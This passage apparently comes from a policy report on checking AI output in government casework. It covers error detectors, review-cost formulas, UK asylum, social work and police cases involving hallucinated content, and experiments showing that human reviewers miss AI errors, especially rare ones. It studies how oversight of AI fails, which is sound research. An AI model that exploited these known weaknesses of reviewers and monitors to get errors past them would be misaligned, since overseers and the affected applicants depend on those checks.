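Conformal methods are still better than choosing a round number as the threshold. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found them generally reliable for identifying overconfident answers to medical questions. An agency that uses one should publish the target and the date and type of the cases used for calibration, so others can judge whether the guarantee still applies.

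### New cases, new law and new models

A novelty trigger can detect when cases stop resembling those the agency tested. Software can turn each file into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar files have similar numbers. It then measures the distance from a new file to the nearest tested ones and sends the new file to an official if that distance is too large.

This works best for files that differ as a whole, such as an application in another language. But in a 40-page file about rent and wages, one sentence about a nephew would hardly change the numbers. Counting similar tested cases is cruder but easier to explain. The office lists legally relevant features, such as self-employment or a relative's child, and requires a review if fewer than, say, 20 tested cases have the same combination as the new file.

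Both methods should use the original documents, because the summary leaves out the nephew and makes Joan Pell look like a single employee in a rented flat, one of the most common types of applicant.

A new law is the easiest kind of novelty to detect because its start date is known. The office can send every case under the new rules to an official until it has tested the model on those rules. It has to sort cases by the date the law applies to, which may not be the date of the decision. For example, a claim for May could need the old rules even if the office decides it in July.

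The model can't be relied on to detect the change. Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models without internet access about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, and only one answered correctly. Supplying the law helps only if all the relevant law is included. When *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models with part of the relevant law missing, one Korean model, HyperClovaX-14B, identified the information as insufficient in only 43% of cases.

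Sarker therefore puts fixed filters in front of the model. They let through only documents that apply in the right place, were in force on the relevant date and have not been replaced. If no document passes, the system must report that it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer. Sarker also proposes reviewing legal sources more often if they change frequently or many decisions depend on them.

An agency may not notice that a model version has changed, because the supplier may not announce it. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups to rate the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. The ratings were mostly stable, but three changes to the services shifted them while leaving little or no trace in the interface. These were consumer chatbots, and an agency may be able to reduce the problem by requiring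 a fixed version in its contract.

A newer version isn't always more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, produced false case citations 1.23% of the time, compared with 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1.

An agency can use Vasilyev's approach to detect changes in the system. Every night, software could run 200 old cases with known results through the system and alert staff if more results than usual have changed. This costs little and works even if the supplier hasn't announced a change.

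### A confident error on a familiar case

Joan Pell's summary is easier to flag automatically than many others. The refusal triggers the rule for high-stakes cases, the income figures conflict, and checking each sentence for a source should show that the telephone call has none.

Suppose instead that her form and payslips both show €1,700, the summary contains no invented facts, and the office has no rule about refusals. The only mistake is that the nephew is missing. She is therefore assessed as living alone and is €100 over the limit, although she is well under the limit for two people.

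The model gives "lives alone" a high probability because most applicants with similar papers do. If the scanner garbled the handwritten note, ten repeated summaries will agree, and a second model will work from the same bad scan. Every sentence in the summary has a source in the file. The case resembles hundreds that the office has tested, and neither the law nor the model has changed.

All of these detectors rely on variation, contradiction or an unfamiliar pattern, so they miss a mistake that a model makes every time on an ordinary-looking case. A conformal threshold doesn't help, because it only sorts cases by the detectors' scores.

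Missing information may hardly affect a model's uncertainty scores. *Knowing When to Abstain* found that removing key details from medical questions changed the models' uncertainty much less than giving them the option not to answer did.

Joan Pell's case would still reach an official if a rule required review of every refusal, if the case were picked at random, or if she complained, because none of these depends on the case looking unusual.

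### The work and the errors left in 1,000 cases

Whether a detector is worth using depends on how many errors it finds and how much work it creates. An office can calculate both from six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of cases | 1,000 |
| e | Share of outputs that are wrong | 5% |
| s | Share of wrong outputs that the detector flags | 80% |
| f | Share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake | 10% |
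| t | Time per review | 12 minutes |
| h | Share of flagged errors that reviewers catch | 60% |

The review workload is N(es + (1 − e)f)t, where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong, s is the share of wrong outputs the detector flags, f is the share of correct outputs it flags, and t is the review time per case. Of the 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. The detector flags 40 of these and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so reviewers receive 135 cases. At 12 minutes each, these take 27 hours.

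The number of errors that get through is Ne(1 − sh). Reviewers catch 24 of the 40 flagged errors, so 26 of the original 50 remain. Ten of these were never flagged, and reviewers missed the other 16.

Reviewing every file would take 200 hours. If reviewers still caught 60% of the errors, 20 would remain, and the office would have spent 173 extra hours to catch six more. Reviewers might catch less than 60%, because only one file in twenty would contain an error and they could start to skim.

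The office can also move the threshold. A lower one flags more errors but also more correct outputs. The values of s and f in the first and third rows are invented, but the pattern is typical of such detectors:

| Threshold | s | f | Flags | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 44 | 8.8 | 35 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 135 | 27 | 26 |
| Low | 90% | 30% | 330 | 66 | 23 |
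| Review everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

Moving from the high to the medium threshold takes about two hours of work for each extra error caught. The next step takes 13 hours per error, and reviewing all remaining cases takes about 45. Thirteen hours is reasonable to stop a wrongful eviction, but not to correct an overpayment of ten euros. The formula counts both as one error, so an office should apply it separately to refusals and minor corrections.

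Demir handles this by giving a wrong citation more weight than an unnecessary review. If a wrong citation is weighted ten times as heavily, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. Nobody has measured the true ratio for legal research, and a benefits office would have to judge the harm itself.

A second detector helps only if it catches different errors. Suppose the office adds one with the same 80% and 10% rates. If the two work independently, together they flag 48 of the 50 errors. If they miss the same ten errors, they still flag only 40, but the office could have about 220 flags to review, which would take 44 hours. The shared mistakes that Manrique and colleagues found suggest that two language models would flag somewhere between 40 and 48 of the errors.

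Better reviews can help more than extra flags. If officials spent 18 minutes on each of the 135 cases and this raised h from 60% to 80%, the work would take 40.5 hours and leave 18 errors. That is better than both the low threshold and a review of everything at 12 minutes per case. The office would have to use planted mistakes to measure whether the extra six minutes would help that much.

The share of flags that catch real errors also falls as models improve. If the error rate drops from 5% to 1% and the detector stays the same, the detector flags eight wrong outputs and 99 correct ones. Reviewers still have more than 21 hours of work, but only about one flag in 13 marks a real error, compared with three in ten before. An office that gets a better model should therefore reset the detector's threshold, or its officials will spend nearly all their review time confirming that the model was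 right.

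## Checking in practice: asylum, social work and police in Britain

British evidence on how long human review takes and how many errors it catches comes from asylum interviews, social workers' notes and a police report about football supporters. Much of it consists of staff's comments on their tools, and only a small part measures time or errors.

### Asylum: specialists read the summaries first

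The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, tested two generative AI tools between May and December 2024. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country and summarises what it finds. Officials may not decide a claim from either tool's output alone.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had an AI tool with colleagues who didn't. The summary tool had 60 users in its first eight-week phase and 45 in its second, with 15 officials in the comparison group each time. The search tool had 50 users and a comparison group of 30. The department picked offices that were available, so those offices may not be typical.

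| Finding | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Officials with summaries went through transcripts 23 minutes faster (32%) | Officials' own logs: 334 cases with the tool, 95 without |
| Officials with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case | Officials' own logs: 270 cases with the tool, 214 without |
| 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete | Technical specialists, who checked every summary |
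| Decisions were about as sound with the tools as without | Quality reviewers, who checked a sample of unstated size |
| 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries | A survey with 26 answers, so probably six people |
| The summaries didn't influence decisions | The opinion of users in 11 interviews |

The specialists withdrew the faulty 9% of summaries before any decision-maker saw them, and those cases went ahead without one. The evaluation doesn't report how long this check took, and the 23-minute figure doesn't include it.

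The missing figure, the time a specialist takes to check a summary, could cancel the whole saving. Of every 100 summaries, 91 reached a decision-maker and saved 23 minutes each, an average of about 21 minutes per summary produced. If a specialist needs longer than that to compare a summary with its transcript, the tool takes more staff time than it saves. Officials without the tool took about 72 minutes to go through a transcript, and a specialist looking for omissions has to read it too.

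If the Home Office dropped the specialists' check after the pilot, about one summary in 11 would reach a decision-maker with a fault in it. The finding on decision quality wouldn't apply, because officials in the pilot used only summaries that had passed the check. That finding is weak anyway without a sample size. If reviewers looked at 50 decisions from each group and normally found five unsound ones, two or three more in one group would look like chance.

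The department also found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality. It had too few cases to test properly for differences between other groups of applicants.

It is unclear how officials saved the time, but an official who spends 49 minutes on a transcript instead of 72 is probably reading some of it less closely, having already seen from the summary which parts seem to matter. The Home Office maintains that the summary replaces no stage of the process, and users described it as a reminder of what the claim was about. Eleven people believed that it didn't influence them, but their belief is poor evidence.

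Some users saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. This was a poor trade-off, since a page number would let an official check a statement in seconds. The users who saved little time may also have been the ones who went back to the transcript.

According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index the sources. That could matter in a dispute over whether the official's involvement was meaningful under British data protection law. But applicants aren't told when officials use the tools in their cases, according to *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event page from the university SOAS. An applicant who described two arrests in her interview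 would therefore have no reason to ask whether the summary mentioned only one.

In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to parliament, Norris (2025) reported that all asylum decision-makers had the search tool and that the summary tool would follow in the new year. In March 2026, Norris still described both as piloted. When a member of parliament asked in April how the department was monitoring early use, Norris replied that officials can't use the summary tool to decide a claim. This is reassuring about who makes the decision, but it doesn't show how many summaries are wrong. The Home Office should keep having specialists check at least a random sample of summaries and publish the share they reject.

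### Social work: checking a note from memory

The AI transcription tools that social workers use record a conversation, such as one during a home visit, and draft the case note or assessment from it. A social worker often has less to check the draft against than an asylum official, who can compare a summary with a transcript.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied these tools in *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools. The study covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Interviews like these can identify problems but can't measure how often they occur.

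Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the results in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers told the institute they had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. They also described invented statements in care records.

Some workers seem to look for such statements more carefully than others. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the report's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools, but their views of the tools' accuracy and of the "human in the loop" vary significantly. One worker might read a draft line by line and another might skim it, and the council would count both notes as checked. Parker, another member of the institute, warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that poorly reviewed notes could have serious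 consequences.

Social workers' warmest praise was for no longer having to take notes, which let them give their full attention to the person in front of them. But this also makes checking harder, because without handwritten notes as a separate record, they have to check the draft against memory. Suppose a mother says her partner "sometimes shouts" and the draft says he "often shouts at the children". A worker who reads the draft that afternoon will probably notice, but after a week and ten more visits she may not. Councils should set a deadline for checking, such as the end of the next working day, and ask workers to jot down the two or three most important facts.

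Some errors can be found only by comparing many notes. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's needs when it summarised care notes. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men, and the model was more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. A social worker who reads that a woman "needs some help at home" will find the sentence true, so the council or the supplier has to compare summaries to detect the pattern. It is unclear which models councils use, so their tools may be better or worse than Gemma.

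Dumfries and Galloway, a council in the south of Scotland, has one of the clearer rules. Stephen Morgan, who directs its social work services, said in the same webinar that workers must edit every note, take responsibility for it and copy it into the council's case system themselves. Their line managers then do a further check.

Requiring workers to edit a note is better than requiring them to click an approval button, because software can detect a note pasted in unchanged. But a worker can comply by moving a comma, and an accurate note may need no edits.

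The managers' check worries me less for its existence than for its aim.

Morgan said managers make sure records are personal to the child or family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". A manager who wasn't at the visit can judge the style of a note but not whether it is true. If staff remove the signs of machine writing but leave a false statement, later readers will have less reason to doubt it. Where a council keeps the recordings, a manager could check five minutes of one against the note.

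Morgan reported average savings of up to nine hours a week on administration in the pilot team. The council has trained 1,100 staff, about 300 of whom use the tool regularly, and it plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time. It decided not to use the time saved to cut costs, but Morgan said some other areas had seen it as a chance to give social workers more cases. With more cases, a social worker would have more notes to check and less time for each.

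Few councils seem to be looking into this. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

### Police: a match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on 6 November. Such groups bring together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at events. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police, whose written report later turned out to include a match that had never been played.

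The best accounts of what happened are a preliminary letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and a report by members of parliament, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | An officer talks to Dutch police about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and later disposes of his handwritten notes |
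| 9 October | The group's chair asks the force for a clearer rationale for excluding the supporters |
| 10 October | A police commander replies with a letter that contains false claims, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group advises the club to exclude the supporters |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a new police report that mentions the invented match |

The report claimed that Maccabi had played West Ham United on 9 November 2023. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The invented match can't have influenced the original advice, which the group had given eight days earlier. But the commander's letter of 10 October already contained other claims from an AI search. Cooke found that the police didn't repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the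 group on 16 October, though he assumed the errors were in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

Several people could have stopped the false text. According to the committee, the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the most senior officers didn't know about it at first. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure to validate such material, but some of the report's contents bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The officer who wrote the report got approval from the force's leadership. The group's chair had asked for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the committee concluded that the group didn't challenge the police enough.

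The force therefore had reviewers with the right skills, but nothing ensured that the report reached them. Anyone who looked up West Ham's past fixtures would have found the mistake within a minute.

Cooke's letter lists eight inaccurate or exaggerated statements in the report and traces only the invented match to AI. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but Dutch police told the inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but somebody had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal. The committee later saw confidential evidence that Copilot was also the source of some key claims about Amsterdam.

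Both Cooke and the committee blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. The officers had come to see the supporters as unusually dangerous, and Copilot's text fitted that view. A check limited to passages marked as AI-generated would have missed the errors that people made.

It would also have needed somebody to mark the passages. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told the committee in December that the information about the match came from "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he hadn't known, but criticised him for not finding out. As with the American humanities grants, the people at the top didn't know that a chatbot had supplied part of the case.

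The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. According to the IOPC, the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists two recommendations on AI. The first is that chief constables should set up robust quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. The second is that new guidance should tell members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify its output.

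Both recommendations are sensible, but they work only if staff admit to using AI. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. That may not help much either, because the Copilot search was already unauthorised. A more reliable trigger for review would be a force sending an outside body a report that supports restricting what people may do. Whenever that happens, the force's intelligence staff should check the source of every factual claim, whether a person or AI wrote it.

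### More letters, the same staff

Officials also have to read submissions that members of the public write with AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which AI may have caused a surge in requests that strained a public service. In nearly all of them, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the procedure themselves.

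Schmitz and colleagues' British examples include Money Claims Online, a court service for people who are owed money, and public consultations on councils' local plans for development. They classify both as receiving more submissions and more complex ones. The clearest growth figure in the study comes from Germany, where some social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before. The courts largely attributed the rise to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

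To find the cases, Schmitz and colleagues had a language model search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, which produced 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if it met three conditions:

- AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit
- there was evidence that demand had changed
- an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI

A person reviewed every case before it entered the final set. Officials made the attribution in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

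These cases are good evidence that officials in many places believe AI is adding to their work. They can't show how much it adds, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge. Only 25 of the cases have figures on volume, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The selection also favours services whose staff noticed something odd about the text, so it may miss surges in short online forms.

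Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with some cases in both groups. Longer requests are harder to review because an official has to find the decisive fact. Joan Pell's handwritten note takes a minute to read. If she asked a chatbot to improve it, she might send eight pages of legal argument, with the mention of her nephew on page six.

Suppose an office has 200 hours a month for review, enough for 600 cases at 20 minutes each. Cases then rise by 55%, to 930, and the office can't hire anyone.

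| What the office does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviews every case in the same total time | 13 minutes per case |
| Keeps 20 minutes and lets the rest wait | 330 more cases in the queue each month, or 1,980 after six months |
| Keeps 20 minutes and reviews fewer cases | 35% of cases get no review |

If the submissions also double in length, the 13 minutes have to cover twice as many pages.

Managers will be tempted to shorten the reviews, because a hurried review looks the same in the statistics as a careful one, while long waiting times are visible and auditors can count unreviewed cases. An office should therefore set a minimum time for reviewing serious cases and publish the length of the resulting queue. The delay will hurt new applicants more than people whose payments continue.

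Governments can also discourage requests through fees and compulsory appointments. These work quickly, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced their own AI tools, for instance to analyse the sentiment of comments on local plans. Such tools may not save enough time to keep up with requests. The 32% time saving in the asylum pilot would let the same staff go through 47% more transcripts, which is less than the 55% rise in the German courts. Checking the summaries would use up some of the time saved.

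## Experiments on officials who review AI advice

In a working office, nobody knows how many mistakes reviewers miss, because finding out would take a second, better review. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing in advance which AI answers will be wrong and counting how many of the wrong answers participants accept.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

The trial closest to benefits work concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American scheme once known as food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers, with four years' experience on average, from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were deliberately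 hard and reflected common errors in real SNAP cases. Two experts confirmed the correct answer to each question.

A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, which the researchers had generated beforehand. The researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100% by making up to 21 of the 45 suggestions wrong. For each wrong suggestion, they used the most plausible wrong answer that the models had produced.

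| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but the average hides what happened when it was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
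| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Caseworkers answered three-quarters of the easy questions correctly without help, but only 30% after a wrong suggestion. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell at every level of difficulty.

The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality.

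They also rejected a lot of good advice. With the best chatbots they scored 76%, although copying every suggestion would have scored at least 96%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much bigger problem than wrong advice, because chatbots keep improving. Their view is reasonable for a tool that helps people apply. Wrong advice matters more in a review before a refusal, because an official who follows it may give up a correct answer of her own, whereas ignoring a correct suggestion leaves her no worse off than without the chatbot.

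The trial can't show how well government officials would do. These caseworkers advise applicants on many programmes and don't decide claims, so officials who handle only SNAP might know the rules better. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, and the caseworkers typically spent about 37 seconds on a question, with or without a chatbot. The results therefore show whether people recognise a wrong answer from memory, not what an official would find with the manual open. Each question also came with the client's details on a card, so the trial didn't test whether an official would notice that a summary had left out Joan Pell's nephew.

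### Overseers of a discriminatory system

A reviewer can check an answer about a deduction against a rule, but discrimination is harder to see in a single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to pay back in a game. They used the results to train software that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

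Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair, as if lending to them or hiring them. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair system's recommendations, and a third had the generic system's. The researchers told those with recommendations which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums or paid back more money.

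The warning made no visible difference, as participants gave the discriminatory system's advice the same weight as the fair system's. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a preference for men with the generic system. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

Yet even when the system graded one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are correcting the right things. They can reject nearly half of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because a slight push in the same direction adds up over many decisions.

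The payment rule weakens the comparison with public administration. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system in every choice than they did by using their own judgement, so they had a financial incentive to discriminate. A benefits official has no such bonus and has a legal duty to treat people equally. But she may have a target for closed cases, and in follow-up interviews the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The results support this conclusion for numerical grades, but the experiment did not test generated text.

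In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Gaudeul and colleagues group this experiment with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's work on public sector decisions, as research in which people's reliance on AI depended on whether it supported what they already believed.

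Selective trust differs from automation bias and is in some ways better, because an official who disagrees with the software will say so. But he may miss a mistake that he and the software share. If he suspects that applicants understate their income, a summary that puts Joan Pell's income at €1,900 will look right to him. The Birmingham police officers who already considered the Maccabi supporters dangerous accepted an invented match in much the same way.

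### Checking a draft against its source

The SNAP and police experiments tested advice that a person can accept or reject at a glance. Reviewing a generated letter or summary takes longer, and the results vary more.

The least encouraging result comes from a medical experiment, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors a detector flags, as assumed in the detection chapter's calculation for 1,000 benefit cases, 26 of 50 errors remain. If they catch 30%, 38 remain.

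Review of dictated notes looks much better. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But these reviewers had an easier job than people checking a language model's output, where mistakes read like the rest of the text. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and the drafts had so many errors that anyone reading them would expect to find more. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, more than twice the time available in an office that budgets two minutes per approval.

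*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (May 2026), a trial from Stanford, gives more reason for hope about legal work. It tested an assistant that helps courts decide whether to rule against someone who never answered a lawsuit. The cases were brought by companies that buy old debts. The assistant recommends an outcome and quotes the passages and tables in the filings that it relies on. Law students who used it were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it.

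This is the combination that agencies want, and the precise quotations probably helped, since a student could compare each one with the filing in seconds. But comparing people with and without the tool doesn't show how often students accepted the assistant's mistakes. The SNAP trial showed that average accuracy can rise while people do badly on the cases where the AI is wrong. The participants were also students in an experiment, and a court clerk with a hundred files waiting may check fewer quotations.

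### The prevalence effect

The advice in all these experiments contained more errors than a good system would produce. That matters because people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that in the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%.

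The searchers don't lose their ability to see the target. They become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures. If *H* is the share of targets that a person reports and *F* the share of harmless items that she reports by mistake, then

- sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an official objects to 84% of wrong letters and 16% of correct ones. Her *d′* is about 2 and her *c* is 0. If wrong letters become rare and her criterion rises to 0.5, she objects to 69% of the wrong letters and 7% of the correct ones. She can still tell good letters from bad as well as before, and her *d′* is still 2, but she now misses almost twice as many errors.

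*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) shifted strongly, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift may be smaller than the reported average, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

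The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians screening mammograms missed cancers when 1% of cases contained cancer, although clinicians found the same cancers when half the cases did. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because the 1% condition looked like screening real patients and the 50% condition was obviously an experiment.

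If the same thing happens with text, reviewers would be more likely to miss each remaining error as the model improves. For example, if an office's model went from 50 wrong summaries per 1,000 to 10, there would be fewer errors, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

Nobody seems to have shown this yet for people who check AI-written text. The SNAP trial comes closest, because it varied the share of wrong suggestions from 0% to 47%. Caseworkers' agreement did not change significantly with that share. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because caseworkers with the best chatbots saw at most two wrong suggestions each, too few to measure how often they missed one.

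Differences in feedback also give reason to expect a smaller effect in offices. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Benefits officials rarely get this feedback, and may learn of a wrong refusal months later or never.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate in AI drafts, but its reviewers were also AI. In 540 separate sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts under instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. When told the true error rate, the model checked more as that rate rose. Checking every line took 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of 10 hours, so under these assumptions it saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

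Human reviewers may be different, but the arithmetic applies to anyone who manages them. At an error rate of 2%, reading everything would look like a waste of time. But if the office valued a wrong refusal at 100 hours, a full check would become worthwhile at error rates above 0.45%. Officials shouldn't have to guess how many hours to assign to a wrong refusal while they work through a queue.

### What helps reviewers

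Many experiments have tested remedies for automation bias, but most did not involve government work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier tests of wrong AI advice on choosing a car, eating well and solving a maze. Four remedies matter most for public administration.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 72 questions alone and then discussed each one with a language model before giving a final answer. Their accuracy was 55% alone, where guessing would have given 50%, and 71% after the discussion. The model alone scored 75%. People showed some judgement, moving less towards the model's view when it was wrong.

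All participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. It does show that an initial answer is of little use when the person giving it is barely more accurate than chance. A one-line note from a Nevada referee who ran the hearing would be far more useful.

#### Highlighted doubts

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether people check more when the screen shows how uncertain the model is. One version showed uncertainty for the whole answer, another for individual relations (roughly, the connections an answer asserts), and a third for single words or parts of words.

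| Uncertainty shown for | What people did | When the AI was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | Reported searching the internet | 40% | 51% |
| Relations | Clicked a link | 12% | 20% |
| Relations | Searched the web | 16% | 34% |

People checked wrong answers no more than right ones, both when the answers had word-level marks and when they had no marks. Word-level marks may be too noisy.

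Marking relations seems the most promising of the three for a benefits office, because people focused more of their checking on the wrong answers. But they still searched the web for only about a third of those answers, and highlights can't mark what a summary leaves out.

#### Required reasons

Most of the evidence here is about explanations that the AI gives. Explanations did not affect the Dutch police officers' trust in the system's recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, reports another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

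Researchers seem to have neglected whether officials review better when they have to write down their own reasons. Singapore's framework suggests written justifications for high-risk approvals, which is plausible, but much depends on what the form requires. An official can write "summary is accurate" without reading anything, but she has to open the file if the form requires the household size and the page where she found it.

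#### Limits on caseload

The EDPS wants a maximum workload per shift, but there also seem to be no direct tests of such limits on officials who review AI output. Visual search studies have produced mixed results about time. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between tasks with short time limits and tasks with none, though the timed tasks were often simpler. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other research in which a forced delay did reduce the shift in the criterion.

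These experiments are a poor guide to casework, because a person can take in a picture within seconds but can't read a 40-page file in two minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers caught none of the faulty drafts when they could look nothing up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Likewise, an official who has no time to open the source can't find a contradiction with it, however alert she is. That justifies a caseload limit without waiting for a trial.

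Planting errors is another option, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection more than having two people screen each mammogram.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

The American researcher Ben Green has made the best-known argument that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. It runs roughly as follows:

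1. Governments allow agencies to use risky tools on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can tell when the tool is wrong.
3. Experiments show that people generally can't do this reliably.
4. The rule therefore leaves the harm in place while making the tool look safe, and it shifts blame from the agency and the supplier to the official at the end of the line.

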